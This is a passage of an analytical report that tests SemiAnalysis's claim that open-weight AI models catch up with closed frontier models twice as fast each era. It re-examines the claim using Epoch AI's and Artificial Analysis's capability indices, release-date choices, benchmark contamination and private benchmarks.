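Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in all three eras, in which a leader advances and rivals copy it. Rivals can copy faster through distillation, which means training a model on the leader's outputs. "Nothing stays secret forever," they write, so only the time it takes to copy an advance is uncertain.

The first era fits this account fairly well, because DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of the era's last closed model. But o1-preview had opened the next gap three months before V3 appeared, so the closed laboratories never lost their overall lead. In the reasoning era, R1-0528 caught up with o1 after o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already surpassed it, and Cloutier and colleagues name no open model that matched those two within the era. The catch-up times measure how long an era's first advance stays exclusive to closed models, not how long open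 models take to reach the frontier, which they may not have done in the reasoning era.

Open models have come closest to fully catching up in the agentic era. By August 2026, Kimi K3 had passed even Claude Fable 5 on the composite, although SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their own work.

Closed laboratories also released frontier models more often. The average interval between releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third, when OpenAI and Anthropic led. Dividing each catch-up time by the average interval shows how many rounds of closed releases passed before open developers caught up.

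| Era | First closed model | Matching open model | Catch-up time | Average interval between frontier releases | Catch-up time in intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (timed from ChatGPT, 30 November 2022) | Llama-3.1-405B (23 July 2024) | 19.7 months | 213 days | 2.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
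| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Measured in closed releases, the lag shows no downward trend. Open developers have taken between two and three closed release cycles to match the first model of each era, and the latest figure is almost the same as the first. The lag in months has fallen roughly fourfold, but so has the time between closed releases.

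This comparison is rough, because a release every 51 days probably brings a smaller improvement than one every 213 days. Still, it suggests that much of the halving happened because closed and open developers both sped up. A closed laboratory's advance stays exclusive for about as many releases as before, but the laboratory has only a quarter of the time to earn money from it.

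## Does the catch-up time really halve?

The claimed halving rests on three catch-up times: 19.7 months for the early scaling era, 8.5 for the reasoning era and 4.8 for the agentic era. These give only two ratios, 0.43 from early scaling to reasoning and 0.57 from reasoning to agentic. Cloutier and colleagues call the trend "remarkably consistent". The catch-up time does halve per era on average, since 4.8 is about a quarter of 19.7.

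The trend looks even more regular when measured in calendar time. The catch-up time fell to 0.43 times its earlier value over the 21.4 months between ChatGPT and o1-preview, and to 0.57 times its earlier value over the 14.4 months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Both falls work out at one halving about every 17.5 months.

Two ratios are still very little evidence, because three numbers in random order will decrease from first to last one time in six. Each catch-up time also depends on which closed model SemiAnalysis measured from, what start date it used, and which open model it counted as having caught up. It could reasonably have made each of these choices differently.

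### When open models matched GPT-3.5

Llama-3.1-405B stopped the first clock in July 2024 with ten points to spare, which leaves room for an earlier match.

Mixtral-8x7B, from December 2023, is the earliest candidate. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GPT-3.5 on seven benchmarks and found it ahead on five and slightly behind on two. On GSM8K, the only one of the seven that SemiAnalysis also uses, Mixtral scored 58.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. In Arena's blind votes in December 2023, Mixtral had a rating of 1121, and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1117 and 1105. A four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of votes, which is practically a tie. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) had the two models debate each other and recorded 21 ties and four wins for Mixtral.

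Programming was Mixtral's weakness. It solved 40.2% of the HumanEval problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its own models, reports 68.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 40.2% seems to be for the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, so the assistant version may have done better. But a 28-point deficit on HumanEval lowers the composite score by nearly 8 points, and no published result suggests that Mixtral could make that up on the other tests. Mixtral therefore matched GPT-3.5 in users' judgment after about 12 months, but probably not on SemiAnalysis's tests.

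Llama-3-70B, which Meta (2024) released on 18 April 2024, has a much better claim. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3 8B* reproduces Meta's scores for it, and *MMLU-Pro* reports an independent result on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The other figures below come from Meta's paper, which also covers Mistral's larger Mixtral-8x22B, released the same month.

| | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.2 | 68.0 | 81.6 |
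| Mixtral-8x22B (April 2024) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3-70B (April 2024) | 56.2 | 81.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (July 2024) | 73.3 | 89.0 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 90.2 | 96.1 |

Both April models beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three tests. With the best score in each column set to 100, as in SemiAnalysis's method, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 75.4 and Llama-3-70B 87.5. The fourth test in the composite, TriviaQA, is missing, but Llama-3-70B would have to trail on it by more than a third of the best score to end up behind. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* ranks the model fifth among the 50 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

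Published scores imply that Llama-3-70B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after 16.6 months, but the result would have been close on SemiAnalysis's own scale. The calculation behind that figure gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.4, very close to SemiAnalysis's 75.7, but it gives Llama-3.1-405B 99.2, and SemiAnalysis measured only 86. Either Llama-3.1-405B scored very badly on TriviaQA, or it scored lower in SemiAnalysis's tests than in Meta's. If Llama-3-70B had lost the same 13 points, it would have finished at about 74, just short of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

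### Old release dates and newer versions

More seriously, SemiAnalysis may have measured o1's catch-up time from the release of o1-preview but tested the finished model, and the same mismatch may affect GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 and o1-preview on 28 July 2025. Microsoft also sold o1-preview and set the same retirement date for it.

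In August 2026, ordinary customers could still use two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to 6 November 2023 and 1 February 2024, and the finished o1 of 17 December 2024. OpenAI sometimes arranges special access to retired models, so SemiAnalysis could have tested the originals, but Cloutier and colleagues don't mention having such access.

Raschka's results give a second clue about which version of o1 SemiAnalysis tested. Raschka found that DeepSeek's R1, when it came out in January 2025, had reached a level that a closed model first reached 130 days earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024, so on that index R1 caught up with o1-preview in 4.3 months. SemiAnalysis puts R1 12.1 points behind "o1", which makes more sense if it tested the finished o1, a much stronger model than o1-preview.

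Counted from the finished model's release, R1-0528 took 5.3 months to catch up instead of 8.5.

The same correction has a bigger effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-3.1-405B came 8.5 months after the November 2023 version and 5.7 months after the February 2024 version. This probably corrects too much, because the updates may have changed the model little. The March and June 2023 versions were only 12 points apart on Arena, and people had been using something similar since ChatGPT appeared. The original date is therefore easier to defend for GPT-3.5 than for o1.

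This problem doesn't affect the agentic era, because its closed models were less than a year old when SemiAnalysis published its study. If SemiAnalysis did mix up versions, it lengthened only the older catch-up times, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

### Other pairs of models

Starting the agentic era with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5, gives a catch-up time of 6 months instead of 4.8. The end date is fairly firm. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Z.ai's coding subscribers got the matching model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, only three days before its weights came out.

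An open model also caught up quickly long before the agentic era. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after about 7.5 months, but SemiAnalysis leaves this pair out of the trend, which uses only the first closed model of each era. That rule makes some sense, because the first model introduces the new method, but it gives the ChatGPT period a great deal of weight. In 2023 open developers had to learn how to train large assistants at all, which they never had to do again.

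The fastest match supports SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the composite. Raschka dates Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, and Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, so this catch-up took about 1.6 months. That figure needs some caution because SemiAnalysis published on 21 August, 73 days after Fable 5 came out, and so could not have observed a catch-up time longer than 2.4 months. If open developers had needed five months, Fable 5 would have counted as unmatched. Recent closed models always have this problem, which makes the latest catch-up times look short.

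Within the agentic era alone, the catch-up time ranges from 1.6 to 6 months, depending on the closed model. The table shows the results of changing SemiAnalysis's choices one at a time and then in combination.

| Choice | Early scaling (months) | Reasoning (months) | Agentic (months) | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's own | 19.7 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.43, 0.57 |
| Agentic era starts with GPT-5.2 | 19.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 0.43, 0.71 |
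| Llama-3-70B matches GPT-3.5 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B matches GPT-3.5 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.69, 0.57 |
| GPT-4o to DeepSeek V3 stands for early scaling | 7.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 1.13, 0.57 |
| Clock starts at the finished o1 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.27, 0.91 |
| Clocks start at the oldest versions still on sale | 8.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.62, 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B, finished o1 and GPT-5.2 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 0.32, 1.13 |

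In every row, the agentic catch-up time is shorter than the early scaling one. Only a rather forced combination of models removes the fall. With the February 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the finished o1 and GPT-5.2, the times are 5.7, 5.3 and 6.0 months. It is therefore fairly safe to say that open developers now catch up faster than they did in 2023, at least on these tests.

The steady halving depends on which models are used to measure the catch-up time. Using Llama-3-70B brings the ratios closer to one half, but starting from the finished o1 puts nearly all of the fall before 2025 and leaves the time almost flat since. Good evidence supports starting from the finished o1, and that choice changes the forecast more than any other, because a fall that has mostly ended is a poor basis for predicting the next era.

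### Months or releases

Even with SemiAnalysis's own dates, the fall in catch-up time disappears when it is measured in closed frontier releases instead of months. Open models took about 2.8 releases to catch up, then 2.2, then 2.9. The interval between releases shrank to 0.56 times its earlier length, and then to 0.43 times that. The catch-up time in months shrank by nearly the same two ratios, in the opposite order.

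Open developers have kept pace with closed ones without gaining on them, and there are at least two possible explanations. Each closed release may help open developers by showing what is possible and supplying outputs to learn from, so faster releases lead to faster copying. Or both groups may be speeding up for the same reasons, such as more chips and AI tools that write much of their code. The release counts fit both explanations equally well.

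The release counts also depend on what qualifies as a release. If a laboratory splits the same yearly progress into four releases instead of two, the count doubles, although customers and rivals are in the same position. The counts are also no more robust than the catch-up times in months. The counts for Llama-3-70B, the finished o1 and GPT-5.2 are about 2.4, 1.4 and 3.6 releases, which would mean that open developers have lost ground since the reasoning era.

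### Looking forward and looking back

Catch-up time is measured forward from a closed model, while lag at release is measured back from an open one. The two can differ greatly for the same open model.

| Open model | Catch-up time on SemiAnalysis's composite | Lag at release on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 19.7 months, from GPT-3.5 | 2.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months, from GPT-5.2 | 3.4 months, from GPT-5.4 |
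| Kimi K3 | 1.6 months, from Fable 5 | 3.1 months |

The lag for GLM-5.2 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of open models' lags, and the other two come from Raschka. Llama-3.1-405B has by far the longest catch-up time and the shortest lag. It came out 71 days after GPT-4o, which is exactly the lag Raschka measured, so it had probably matched GPT-4o on that index. It had also passed every model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In Meta's paper, it beats a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on the three tests compared above. Its catch-up time of 19.7 months is how long GPT-3.5 had gone unmatched, but by July 2024 hardly anyone needed a model to match GPT-3.5.

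Conversely, an open model may match an old closed model quickly while the frontier moves far ahead. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026 but was still behind GPT-5.2 on the composite. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in March, and released GPT-5.5 to developers on 24 April, within days of K2.6. The catch-up time of 4.8 months would be the same if OpenAI had released nothing after November.

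If both are measured on the same scale, an open model's lag at release can't be longer than the time it took to catch a closed model that led when released. Kimi K3's lag is 3.1 months (95 days) but its catch-up time is 1.6 months, so the two figures must come from scales that rate K3 differently. SemiAnalysis's tests put K3 above Fable 5, while the lag puts it level with a closed model from late April, about when GPT-5.5 came out.

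Lags at release have not halved steadily. Raschka's figures are 71 days for Llama-3.1-405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index from the same testing firm, puts the lag at a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and at 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. The steep fall since V3 almost disappears if the count starts five months earlier, at Llama-3.1-405B.

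### Models the laboratories hold back

All these measures use release dates, but a laboratory may have had a model for months before releasing it, as Cloutier and colleagues themselves point out. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do, counting from release dates makes the catch-up time look too short.

They answer that the delay between training and release is not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For a recent comparison, they use the time from the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos to the public release of Fable. Even if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, that delay was only 114 days. If anything, the wait has become shorter, so it can't explain why open models seem to catch up faster now.

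This answers the simplest form of the objection, but a shorter delay can still matter more when the catch-up time has fallen further. GPT-4's delay of 218 days is about a third of the 601-day catch-up time in the early scaling era, while Fable's delay of 114 days is more than three quarters of the 147 days in the agentic era. Adding these delays gives catch-up times of 26.9 and 8.6 months, so the time would have fallen to about a third over the two steps, instead of a quarter. This is only an illustration, because SemiAnalysis does not measure any catch-up time from GPT-4 or Fable, and the delays for GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5, which it does measure from, may have been different. Open developers also take some time between finishing a model and posting its weights.

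Release dates are also partly business decisions. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.5 back for two more months and Moonshot had still released K2.6 when it did, the catch-up time would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.8, even though no open developer had worked faster. A laboratory with a stronger unreleased model can also release it early in response to an open rival.

Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached any given score earlier with private models. This hardly matters to customers, who cannot buy unreleased models, but it means that even a catch-up time of zero would not show whose research is ahead.

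### If the halving continued

If the catch-up time keeps halving every 17.5 months, it would fall to 2.4 months in the next era, for closed models released around May 2027, and to 1.2 months in the era after that, for those released around October 2028. 1.2 months is about 37 days, which is shorter than the current 51 days between closed frontier releases. If open models caught up that quickly with every closed model, and not just the first of an era, one would usually match the frontier before the next closed release.

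The same three numbers allow a much less dramatic forecast. Suppose open developers always need at least three months to train, test and release a model, and only the time above those three months shrinks, to a third with each era:

catch-up time = 3 + 16.7 × (1/3)ⁿ months,

where n is 0 for early scaling, 1 for reasoning and 2 for agentic. This gives 19.7, 8.6 and 4.9 months, closer to SemiAnalysis's results than an exact halving from 19.7, which gives 9.9 for the reasoning era. The next two values are 3.6 and 3.2 months. The close fit is no evidence for a three-month minimum, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can nearly always be made to fit three points. But SemiAnalysis's data cannot rule it out, and the difference between 1.2 and 3.2 months of exclusive sales is large for a company that releases a model every few weeks.

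The date predicted by one such extrapolation has already passed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the lags of open models on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. The best open model was 93 days behind on that day, by Raschka's count on the firm's long-term index.

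Dborin did not take the date very seriously and then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. On coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag grew moderately. This fits Lambert's complaint that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities open models have caught up in.

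It also raises a problem for SemiAnalysis's trend. Programming is the subject of one of the four early scaling tests, none of the reasoning tests and two of the agentic tests. Some of the fall in catch-up time from 8.5 to 4.8 months may have come from testing more programming, which open developers had become good at.

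## Indices that score all years on one scale

The main alternative to SemiAnalysis's eras is to score every model since 2023 on a single scale, plot the best closed and best open scores over time, and measure the gap between the two lines in months. This method doesn't require anyone to set era boundaries or choose which closed model to measure the lag from. Epoch AI maintains one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Artificial Analysis maintains another, the Progress Index. Government testers do the same with their own tests.

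The simplest version of this design gives every model the same tests. Cloutier and colleagues reject it because each test suits only the models of its own time. The two indices avoid this problem by letting different models take different tests.

### How different tests end up on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, describes a statistical way of stitching benchmarks together. It is a form of item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question at the same time. Here the candidates are models, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. For a model of capability C and a benchmark of difficulty D,

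expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a short stretch of the scale. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

A made-up example shows how this links models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, which puts it 10 points above the old model. It scores 27% on the harder benchmark, which puts it 5 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The harder benchmark must therefore be 15 points more difficult than the easier one. If a third model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, it is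 15 points above the old model, which never took that benchmark.

The same arithmetic shows why a saturated test is little help. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points of capability in this example, but going from 98% to 99% adds 3.5, so one faulty question could greatly change a model's capability score. Epoch AI gives more weight to the benchmarks that provide the most information.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and the developers. Developers can choose to publish only flattering results, which is one reason to use the other two sources. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

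This method deals with the objection to using a single set of tests, but not with SemiAnalysis's other reason for using eras, which is that each one brought a different kind of model. A single scale assumes that one general ability lies behind chat, reasoning and long jobs done by agents. The index hardly reflects whatever made Claude Opus 4.5 a turning point for programmers. Opus 4.5 opens the agentic era in the SemiAnalysis study, but it scores 149.97 in Epoch AI's table of September 2026, no higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier.

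### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

Epoch AI has measured the lag of open models on this index twice. Its October 2025 study found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), and Epoch AI rounded this down to three in the headline. The average gap was 7 points, but at times there was no clear gap. When Llama-3.1-405B came out in July 2024, Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released its first reasoning models seven weeks later.

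*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the analysis for Epoch AI with data from January to May 2026. It found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 8 points would mean that the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open models can.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because four months is well inside the first study's confidence interval and the two studies average differently. The first measured the time between the two lines at each score and averaged over the scores. Edwards and Emberson averaged over days. For each day, they found the best open model available and looked back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. A long period without progress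 at the frontier covers many days but few scores, so it has more weight in the second average, and the two results could differ even with identical data.

Both studies are also generous to open models. The first counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, although it scored 125 to 126, because the difference was within the margin of error. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

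A lag of six months fits the 8-point gap better than four months does. Since September 2024, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, more than twice the 6 points a year that older, non-reasoning models gained. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The four-month figure is better read as the time since closed models became *clearly* better than the best open model.

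### How uncertain one model's lag is

In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google released on 18 November 2025. K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, so its lag was 153 days, or 5 months.

But Epoch AI gave K2.6 a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 was already better in August 2025, and the lag was 8.4 months. If it was at the top, no closed model available then scored higher, and there was no lag. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because an error in the scale tends to move neighbouring models together. Edwards and Emberson allowed for this by comparing the models within each recalculation. With the additional results available by September, the interval narrowed to 149.4–152.6 and the possible lag to between 5.0 and 8.4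 months.

Small revisions can also change the lag by months, because it is counted from the release of the first closed model with a higher score. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in May, just under GPT-5's 150, which put it 243 days behind at its release. In September its score was 150.85 and the first closed model above it was Gemini 3 Pro, which reduced the lag to 140 days.

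Epoch AI's September table includes Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, but predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first closed model to score higher than K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6. It was released on 5 March 2026, 144 days (4.7 months) before the date Moonshot gives for the release of K3's weights. Given the interval around K3's score, the gap could be anywhere from 3.1 to 7.5 months.

Commentators disagreed about whether K3 departed from the earlier trend. Interconnects judged that it had cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's scale lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Epoch AI had found that those models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. K3's gap of 4.7 months is towards the short end of that range, but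 only slightly shorter than K2.6's 5.0.

### SemiAnalysis's models on Epoch AI's scale

The September table can also be used to repeat SemiAnalysis's measurement without relying on the tests SemiAnalysis chose. Each catch-up time below runs from a closed model's release to that of the first open model in the table with at least the same score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the time is counted from the release of ChatGPT, as in the SemiAnalysis study.

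| Closed model | Score | First open model to match it | Score | Catch-up time on Epoch AI's scale | Catch-up time on SemiAnalysis's composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 113.0 | Llama-2-70B | 113.6 | 7.6 months | 19.7 months |
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | Llama-3.1-405B | 129.0 | 16.3 months | not given |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | Llama-3.1-405B | 129.0 | 2.3 months | about 7.5 months |
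| o1-preview | 135.8 | DeepSeek R1 | 139.7 | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none by 1 September 2026 | – | more than 2.8 months | about 1.6 months |

The times for the first closed models of the three eras are now 7.6, 4.3 and 4.4 months. The time falls between the first and second eras, then barely changes in the third.

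The first of these numbers is the least certain. SemiAnalysis put Llama-2-70B 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Epoch AI scores the two almost equally, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 118.2, five points more than the June version. The first open model to match that score was Mixtral-8x22B in April 2024, 16.6 months after ChatGPT's release. So the early catch-up time could be more than twice as long as the table shows, which would make the fall before 2025 steeper. But with either version, the catch-up time does not fall a second time between o1-preview and Opus 4.5.

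The most recent rows differ from SemiAnalysis's results in a different way. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 within weeks on SemiAnalysis's composite, but was still 5 points behind it on Epoch AI's scale. K3 was also the first open model to match GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's scale, while on SemiAnalysis's composite GLM-5.2 had done so six weeks earlier. Epoch AI's broader mix of tests may explain part of the difference, since open models have done best on the programming tests that make up half of SemiAnalysis's agentic composite.

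### The two indices from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes a better-known index, the Intelligence Index, but it is a poor tool for measuring progress over years. The firm keeps replacing its tests with harder ones, so scores are comparable only within one version. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the same model had 44 by October, on a newer version of the index.

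One way round this is to apply a single version to every model, old and new. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does so with version 4.1, and runs into the problem that SemiAnalysis warned about. Its tests are hard for the models of 2026, so those of 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order there is partly noise. Version 4.1 ranked a small model called Solar Mini above Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B, and the chart's author removed Solar Mini by hand.

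The lags measured after 2023 may be noisy too. On version 4.1, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, the longest lag in the chart. In Epoch AI's September table it was only 3.4 months behind, because the first closed models to beat it, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Most of the apparent improvement since then depends on which figure for V3 is right. The two sources disagree in the opposite direction about GLM-5.2, which is 3.4 months behind on version 4.1 and 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's scale.

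The Progress Index is meant for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's own evaluations, so it works much like Epoch AI's index but uses only one tester's results. Raschka used it for the December 2026 count. The table lists the lags at release from that count beside those derived from Epoch AI's September scores.

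| Open model | Weights released | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on Epoch AI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | – |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | – |

Ergo is listed as the best American open model, but it was never the best overall. Without it, the lag on the Progress Index rises until R1 and then falls. On Epoch AI's scale, the lag is much shorter in 2024 and early 2025 than it is for K3. The two indices use the same statistical idea but differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

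A small difference in R1's estimated score can change its lag from four months to one, depending on which side of o1-preview the estimate falls. On the Progress Index, R1 had reached the level of o1-preview, released in September 2024. On Epoch AI's scale, it was above o1-preview but below the finished o1, released that December.

The table gives each open model's lag on the day its weights came out. The lag is smallest then and grows daily until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was level with Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December. When Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it was 173 days behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's May scores, and the lag had grown to 243 days by the time GLM-5.1 overtook Kimi K2.5 in April.

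A new closed model does not change this count. When Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead, K3.1 Pro fell further behind in points, but its lag was still counted from the release of Fable 5.1.

A single number also obscures large differences between abilities. Moonshot's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% with K3 to 67% with K3.1 Pro, and its score on the Intelligence Index rose by 11 points. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests that made up the index at the time. If they had equal weight, Terminal-Bench alone would account for about half of the index gain.

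Humanity's Last Exam, the test of specialist knowledge, shows no such jump. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 34–36% for the three best open models and 44% for GPT-5.5. In October, Franzen reported 52% for K3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both sides had improved by about 17 points, so the gap was as wide as before.

### The zero gap predicted for 3 December 2026

Dborin used the Intelligence Index for the straight-line projection that had the lag reaching zero on 3 December. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that runs AI models for paying customers, so the projection comes from a vendor's blog post. It is still useful because it predicts a specific date from a trend much like SemiAnalysis's.

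For a while the prediction looked quite good. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index that day. Willison (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026) noted that this was 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 but 2 points above three other leading closed models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. No earlier model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had done so well against the frontier.

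By the predicted date the gap was wide again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index on 4 December. The gap widened partly because newer closed models had come out and partly because a new version of the index dropped some of the October tests and added others. The Progress Index avoids that problem, and on it Raschka counted a lag of 93 days.

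The straight downward line was bound to fail eventually, because a lag measured back to the first closed model at the same level cannot be less than zero. Dborin's other result, an average lag of just under five months across 18 separate benchmarks with almost no trend, turned out to be the better guide and is much closer to what Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI's two studies allow a rough check on whether the lag is halving. The first covers January 2023 to October 2025, so its average lag of 3.5 months corresponds to about mid-2024. If the lag had then halved every 17.5 months, as SemiAnalysis's catch-up times did, it would have averaged about 1.5 months in early 2026. Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months, or six by the stricter rule. The studies' methods differ too little to explain this discrepancy. The one-scale indices support a lag of two to seven months for the leading open models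 of 2026, depending on the model and the index, and show no sign of a steady halving.

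## Private benchmarks and government tests

All the tests behind SemiAnalysis's composite, and many behind the one-scale indices, mostly use tasks that developers can look up. If open developers have trained on those tasks, or on close imitations of them, some of the catching up may come from better preparation for the tests. Private benchmarks and government evaluations are a way to check this.

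### How a public test loses its value

Contamination often happens by accident. People discuss benchmark questions on websites and post solutions in code repositories, and the programs that collect training text pick them up. A model trained on that text can then reproduce an answer without working it out.

Suppose an open model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 30 of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It gets 42 of the other 70 right, so it scores 72%. If the best closed score on this test rises by 2 points a month, the 12 extra points make the model look six months more advanced than it is. Contamination in closed models makes open ones look further behind, so the measured lag is wrong only if one side has benefited more than the other.

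Developers can also train towards a benchmark without using any of its questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build many reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) that closely resemble the public test. The model gets better at that kind of task, but the improvement may not carry over to a customer's work. They give this as one reason they still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

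Developers cannot copy test tasks that are kept private, and they have a harder time imitating them. This protection is weaker for closed models, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, while an open model can run on the tester's own machines. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, so they have to take the tests on trust.

### Catch-up times on 17 benchmarks

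In spring 2026, the team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared how quickly open models caught up with closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, using about 110 catch-up times. SemiAnalysis uses versions of five of the public benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. It uses none of the private ones, which include WeirdML, two sets of mathematics problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

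On most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every 5% of the score. The catch-up time is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. Suppose the best closed score jumps from 28% to 42% in January, and the best open score jumps from 33% to 41% in September. The January model is the first closed model to cross 35% and 40%, and the September model is the first open model to cross them, eight months later. Since the same two models produce both results, the team would count them once, as a catch-up time of eight months.

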